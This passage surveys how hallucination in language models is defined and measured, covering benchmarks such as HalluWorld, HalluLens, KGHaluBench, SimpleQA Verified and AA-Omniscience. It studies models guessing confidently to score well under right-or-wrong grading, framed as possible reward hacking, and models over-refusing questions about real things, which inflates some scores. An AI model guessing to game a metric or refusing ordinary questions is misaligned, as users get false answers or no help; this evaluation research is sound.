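The formal test is the better guide because an evaluator can compare a statement with a reference, but usually has no reliable way to find out what a model believes. Without the reference to belief, the definition becomes "at least one false claim, relative to a stated reference". This is clear and useful, but it is close to what fact-checkers already check for, and it does not distinguish inventing an answer from repeating an error or guessing wrongly.

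### Three objections and the replies

Liu and colleagues use the example of a web agent that does not know about a "Submit" button to argue against the view that hallucination is a problem of confidence. But they concede that the agent avoids a hallucinated statement by admitting that it is unsure. By their own test, then, the agent has a faulty internal picture but has not hallucinated, which weakens their description of hallucination as inaccurate world modeling.

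Liu and colleagues reject the argument that retrieval or better memory will solve the problem. They say that retrieval only changes the view. A model may still misread a document or handle a conflict badly, and some questions require an inference that no document contains. The concern about how models handle documents is convincing, since models often fail to use passages that contain the right answer. Their example of a question that needs inference is whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. It is a fair example of the limits of retrieval, but it also raises a difficulty for their definition, because someone would have to specify the reference world, including whether birds had time to evolve under the stronger gravity.

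The most practical objection is that a shared definition achieves little because summarization, question answering and web agents need different engineering. Liu and colleagues reply that a common framework can predict where a method will work. For instance, retrieval helps with factual questions, where the reference is a set of documents, but helps much less with running code, where the reference is the state of a program. This is plausible, but an engineer could reach the same conclusion without the formal framework.

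They have a stronger argument in the reporting of results. A claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless the reader knows the reference. An experiment by Valjakka and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They collected 900 answers from three small models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and defined two criteria:

- Reference faithfulness: an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the gold answers do not support.
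- Factual correctness: an answer is hallucinated if it contradicts the gold answers or contains a specific claim that is false.

The faithfulness and factual-correctness criteria differ when a correct answer adds a true detail. A person who applied the factual-correctness criterion, consulting outside sources where necessary, labeled about 45% of the answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 labeled 86% of the same answers as hallucinated when its prompt described faithfulness, and 48% when the prompt described factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less, apparently because it did not count correct additions as hallucinations under either prompt.

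The human labels come mostly from one annotator, although a second agreed closely on a sample of 300 (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study also does not show that factual correctness is the right criterion in general. But the reported rate nearly doubled while the answers and the judge stayed the same, which is good evidence that evaluators should state what they are measuring, as Liu and colleagues demand.

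### HalluWorld: tests with a complete reference

Open questions lack a complete reference world, but games and simulations can have one. Seven of the same researchers used this fact to build a benchmark. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested language models in three settings:

- Gridworlds: 33 small maps with rooms, objects, fires and floods, and 839 questions about them. A program that runs the map works out the correct answers.
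- Chess: 350 questions about positions, such as whether a piece is undefended. A chess program works out the answers.
- Terminal: 529 questions about the logs of an AI agent that was carrying out software tasks on a Linux computer.

The researchers can change one part of the definition while holding the others fixed. They change the view by presenting the same map as a list of objects or as a drawing made of text characters. They create a conflict by adding a notice that contradicts what the model can observe, with the policy that observation takes precedence.

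The terminal labels are less reliable than the others because they depend partly on a model's judgment. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions from records of changes to the computer's files and rated whether each question had a clear answer. Fixed rules then determine the score.

The table gives the percentage of answers that Liu and colleagues count as hallucinated. The last two columns cover only questions that test whether a model recognizes the limits of its evidence. The first three models could "think" before answering. The chess results are for positions without misleading text.

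| Model | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal | Gridworld, uncertainty only | Terminal, uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 23.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.4 | 5.7 | 14.2 | 0.9 | 37.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM-5 | 14.3 | 56.9 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 0.5 | 47.1 |

The best models rarely misread information given to them directly. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about such information, but on 25.3% of questions that required working out the consequences of an event, such as which tiles a flood would cover. Thinking did not always help, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about consequences from 20.1% to 25.2%.

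These percentages are error rates. In the terminal tests, for example, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 94.1% and its hallucination rate was the remaining 5.9%. A model that miscalculates a chess position is therefore counted as hallucinating, although the definition paper warns against using the word for every wrong answer. GPT-5.5's rate in chess was 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it, which suggests that the chess questions mainly test calculation.

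The results probably do not carry over to open questions, since they do not carry over well even from one HalluWorld setting to another. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than o4-mini in the gridworlds but made more than four times as many errors in chess. GLM-5 made no errors on questions about uncertainty in the gridworlds but got a third of them wrong in the terminal. The models have since had successors, so the exact error rates are out of date.

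The GQA task most similar to reading the terminal logs is answering from long retrieved documents. The logs run to tens of thousands of characters, and a model has to find the relevant part, notice when information is out of date and recognize when the answer is missing. The high error rates on uncertainty are a reason to test the same ability in systems that search the web. Another reason is that, on one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%).

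To answer the Nobel question, a closed-book model has to recall the winner from its weights, whereas HalluWorld supplies the details of each situation in the prompt. HalluWorld also has a complete record of the facts in each world, so nobody has to decide whether a claim is false or merely missing from the reference, as a judge would with Storyhouse.

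## How benchmarks count hallucinated answers

In 2022, Ji and colleagues found no GQA dataset with labels for hallucinated content. Researchers have since produced many. Qi and colleagues reviewed 105 automatic methods for evaluating hallucination in GQA and other tasks, and 46.7% came with a new dataset or benchmark. A test of open questions has no complete record of the facts like HalluWorld's, so its designers have to decide what to count, who judges, and how to treat unverifiable answers and questions the model declines to answer.

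### Answers and claims

Scoring whole answers gives different hallucination rates from scoring atomic claims. Bang and colleagues split a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square. If only the background were wrong, the hallucination rate would be 100% by sentence and 33% by claim.

The effect is also large in real data. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on randomly chosen entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question, the models had to write an overview of about 200 words that included three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Among the more capable models, 39.74% of the answers that reached the fact check had one incorrect detail, and 19.09% had two or three. So about 59%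 of these answers contained an error, but only 26–32% of the details were wrong.

Robertson and colleagues also count omitted details as incorrect and include them in a "hallucination rate". An answer that never mentions Williams's children is incomplete, but it contains no invented facts about them.

Unverifiable answers cause a similar problem. Bang and colleagues count them as hallucinations in their short-answer test too, because every question in it has an answer. Cheng and colleagues try to keep such cases out of FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard. Annotators marked a proposed gold answer as inaccurate if they found no support for it online or if sources disagreed, and the researchers dropped the question unless a simple correction could fix it. The remaining questions are easier to grade but don't test how a model handles a real dispute.

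### Who judges

For their short-answer test, Bang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. It was right about 96.67% of abstentions and 95.56% of correctness judgments. In KGHaluBench, the automatic check of details agreed with human judgments 87.74% of the time, and an earlier check of whether the answer is about the right subject agreed 79.19%. These figures are much higher than the near-chance agreement in some early human evaluations, although comparing a short answer with a gold answer is an easier task. A judge that is wrong 4% of the time is still a poor basis for ranking two models that differ by two points.

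A judge may also favor models from its own family. Cheng and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to propose gold answers and to grade responses, and Gemini models took the top two places. Biased grading probably doesn't explain this result, because three people checked each gold answer and a mixed panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking. The way questions were selected could still have helped Gemini, because the test included only questions for which Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, had found an answer that Wikipedia supported.

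Some responses are hard to grade because it is unclear whether the model has answered at all. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade each response ten times, and then they read the responses whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years the character Burt had worked in his department in the TV series *Severance*. The gold answer was seven, and the response was that the show never gives an exact number. A grader could treat this as a false statement about the show or as a polite way of declining to answer.

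### Gold answers that are wrong, old or leaked

SimpleQA Verified is a corrected version of SimpleQA, the factual test by Wei and colleagues. Haas and colleagues reduced the original from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed questions whose sources gave conflicting answers, as well as near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

The new version also replaces many exact numbers with ranges. The original gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 was 8,282, and a grader marked 8,333 wrong. The benchmark now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model had not improved. Strictly speaking, 8,333 is still false, so setting a range means deciding how large an error must be before it counts.

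Haas and colleagues then discarded questions that several leading models had all answered correctly, which brought Gemini's score back down to 55.6. Such filtering keeps a test useful for longer, but it can disadvantage the models used as filters. GPT-4o, one of those models, scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the original.

Gold answers also go out of date. Cheng and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, avoid this by asking only about facts that do not change or that the question ties to a date. Qi and colleagues describe the opposite approach of continually collecting questions about new events. Models can also learn published answers in training, so Cheng and colleagues keep half of their 2,104 questions private. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) released only a tenth of the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience*. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for every evaluation.

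### The three tasks of HalluLens

HalluLens has three new tasks that test for extrinsic hallucination as Bang and colleagues redefined it. The first two use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data.

PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". A language model writes the questions from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of difficulty, with obscure pages counting as harder, and then writes a gold answer to each one from the same page. The researchers checked a sample of the gold answers and found that 97.2% were correct. The questions change with each run, but the scores had an average standard deviation of only about one point.

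LongWiki has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Precision P is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A model could get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so Bang and colleagues also calculate recall R, the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32. They combine the two as

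F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with ten claims, all supported, has 100% precision but 31% recall, for an F1 score of 48%.

NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that do not exist. It uses 8,000 scientific and medical names made by mixing parts of real ones, such as the supposed animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and 1,950 businesses, events and products generated by language models, such as the Storyhouse bookstore. The score is the share of responses that treat the invented thing as real.

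The table gives results for five of the 13 models, in percent.

| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong when it answered | Supported claims in long answers | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

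GPT-4o gave the most correct short answers (52.6%) and had the best precision on long ones, but it ranked tenth on the third task, which asks about invented things. Llama 3.1 8B ranked second on that task, apparently because it declines so readily. It also refused 83% of the questions about real things, so its high rank is weak evidence that it can distinguish real things from invented ones. The Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, and this also improved their scores on the third task.

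All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly useful for showing how much a ranking depends on the task.

### Three rates from the same answers

If two models do equally well on a benchmark but one abstains more often, their hallucination rates depend on which answers go into the denominator. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are an example from KGHaluBench.

Before checking any details, Robertson and colleagues test whether an answer is about the right subject. A program compares the answer with a description of that subject, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning and 30% to shared words. An answer that scores below a set threshold counts as a hallucination. Both models passed this test on 38.80% of the questions. An answer can resemble the description and still get every requested detail wrong, so this figure is not the share of correct answers.

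| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempted answers | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of answers that did not match | 49.0% | 95.9% |

For Llama, the last two rows come from 30.00 / (100 − 31.20) and 30.00 / (100 − 38.80). The third row shows how often a user will encounter a hallucination. The fourth is better for deciding how far to trust an answer once the model has given one, and Robertson's and Bang's groups both report this type of rate. The last row shows how often a model hallucinates when it fails to produce a good answer. Jackson and colleagues use that type of rate, so Gemma's 60.2% would become 95.9% under their method.

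Llama's advantage comes entirely from abstaining. Among the answers that passed the first test, the two models got almost the same share of details wrong (52.46% for Llama and 51.67% for Gemma). KGHaluBench gives three points for an answer with all three details and one point for an abstention. Without the points for abstaining, Llama would have about 18.4% of the available points and Gemma about 18.8%. The published scores, which include those points and an adjustment for difficulty, are 28.89% for Llama and 19.54% for Gemma.

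Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance seems reasonable, but the size of the reward matters. A model that declined every question would earn a third of the points. If we ignore the adjustment for difficulty, it would beat six of the 25 models in the study.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why hallucination persists. They compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or blank one. If a student's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

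- p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p for guessing, and
- 0 for leaving the question blank.

Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this kind of grading it scores slightly higher on average than an honest "I don't know".

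The FACTS Parametric results contain a real case of this. The model o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%, so o3 ranks higher on accuracy. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. This means o3 answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly, a third more than GPT-5, which answered about 31% incorrectly.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same calculation and lists widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Kalai and colleagues conclude that more hallucination tests will achieve little while developers compete on benchmarks like these. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention.

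Their explanation of where the errors come from in the first place is separate from the argument about grading and concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that anyone can turn a language model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or erroneous, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

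where V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. If the training data does not contain someone's birthday, the classifier can do little better than chance, so a well-calibrated model will usually state a wrong date. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training data. If that is true of 20% of the birthdays, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them after pretraining.

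These results assume that the training data contains no errors, so they do not depend on whether hallucinations are judged against the facts or against the training data. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and they point out that error-free data cannot support a false statement. Such a statement is therefore a hallucination under either definition. Real training data does contain errors, so the two definitions still differ in practice.

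### Replies to the argument about incentives

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that it persists in a base model even without incentives to guess. Kalai and colleagues also expect a base model to make errors, whatever its design, so the disagreement is over whether those errors have to reach the user. OpenAI's summary of their paper for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model can do this reliably only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and a new scoring rule does not by itself provide that ability.

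Another objection, raised in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers but do not test how much each contributes. A model may give a false answer because it cannot recall the fact or because training has rewarded it for answering anyway. The paper's experiment compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model recalls an answer about equally poorly in both cases, but the honest response is different.

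Differences between existing models also suggest that benchmark scores only partly explain why models guess. On FACTS Parametric, where the main score gives no credit for abstaining, Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% of the questions, Claude 4.1 Opus 29.9% and GPT-5 mini 67.6%. Their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, so the rates should be much closer together if those benchmarks alone determined how often models guess.

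The calculation showing that right-or-wrong grading favors guessing is still sound, but the claim that changing the grading would greatly reduce hallucination needs evidence. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 under the more specific title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Three closed-book tests and three scoring rules

FACTS Parametric, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience all ask short factual questions without letting the model search. All three use facts about the world as the reference, but their gold answers come from different places:

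- In FACTS Parametric, a Wikipedia page has to confirm each answer. The questions reflect what many users ask about, and five open models all failed every one of them.
- In SimpleQA Verified, the answers come from web pages that the original question writers cited, after Haas and colleagues had resolved or removed conflicts.
- In AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers from official documentation and other authoritative sources. They cover 42 professional and academic topics in areas such as law, health and software.

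The benchmarks also differ in their main scores. Let n be the number of questions, t the number the model attempts, c the number it gets right and i the number it gets wrong. FACTS Parametric uses plain accuracy, c/n. SimpleQA Verified uses the harmonic mean of c/n and c/t, which simplifies to 2c/(n + t). AA-Omniscience uses 100 × (c − i)/n, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one.

For example, two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right.

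| Test | Model that declines | Model that guesses | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | 60 | 64 | 0% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 75 | 64 | Half the model's current score |
| AA-Omniscience | 60 | 28 | 50% |

The guessing model scores higher on the first test and lower on the other two, much lower on the last. No threshold is right for every purpose. A 40% chance of being right is good enough in a pub quiz but not when a nurse asks about a dose. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score when p, the chance of being right, is above k/(1 + k). Jackson and colleagues suggest a half-point penalty for a later version of their index, which would lower the threshold to one third.

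A model's rank can vary widely between benchmarks. In the first published results, Claude 4.1 Opus came first of 36 models on AA-Omniscience, with an index of 4.8, but eighth of 15 on FACTS Parametric, with an accuracy of 33.2%. On SimpleQA Verified, its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, came seventh of 13 with a score of 28.3. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, but it answered 54.1% of those correctly, the second-highest share after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

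The scoring rules do not explain Claude 4.1 Opus's success on AA-Omniscience. Applying the AA-Omniscience rule to the FACTS Parametric results moves the model down from eighth place to ninth. Its success must come more from the questions or from the instructions, which tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. But the same change moves GPT-5 mini up from 14th place to seventh, because that model declined two thirds of the questions.

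AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers so strictly that only three of the 36 models scored above zero at its launch in November 2025. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues also publish a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. In May 2026, the website Live in the Future reported rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which have since had successors.

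GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, and the 86% rate applies only to the other 43%, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. That is about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. Live in the Future put the ratio at 1.51 because it divided 86 by 57, although the two percentages have different denominators.

This rate can also rise while a model improves. At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions. If the questions remained comparable, GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, yet its hallucination rate was five points higher. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer on which it could abstain or be wrong.

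### False claims inside abstentions

All of these rules treat an abstention as harmless, or at least as better than a wrong answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, found that this is not always true. Their benchmark has more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that did not occur in a collection of over two trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. They count any response that does not abstain as a hallucination, because nothing true can be said about something that does not exist.

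Among six widely used open models, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. On average, the models failed 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what the term meant. As in HalluLens, the most cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real and common things.

Jung and Gonen then read 64 of the abstentions. In 23 of them, the model had declined to describe the invented thing but made specific claims about something related. They checked these claims and found false information in 11 of the 23 responses. So 17.2% of the abstentions they read included a hallucination that the benchmark had not counted. The sample is small, and the true share could easily be 10% or 28%. Still, a user who trusted the rest of a response because it began with an honest admission would sometimes be misled.

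When a gold answer exists, graders can catch some false claims in abstentions. For example, under the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, a response that says Barack Obama has three children without naming them is incorrect, because he has two. A question about an invented term has no gold answer that a claim could contradict, so a grader would have to check each claim in the abstention separately, as in FActScore.
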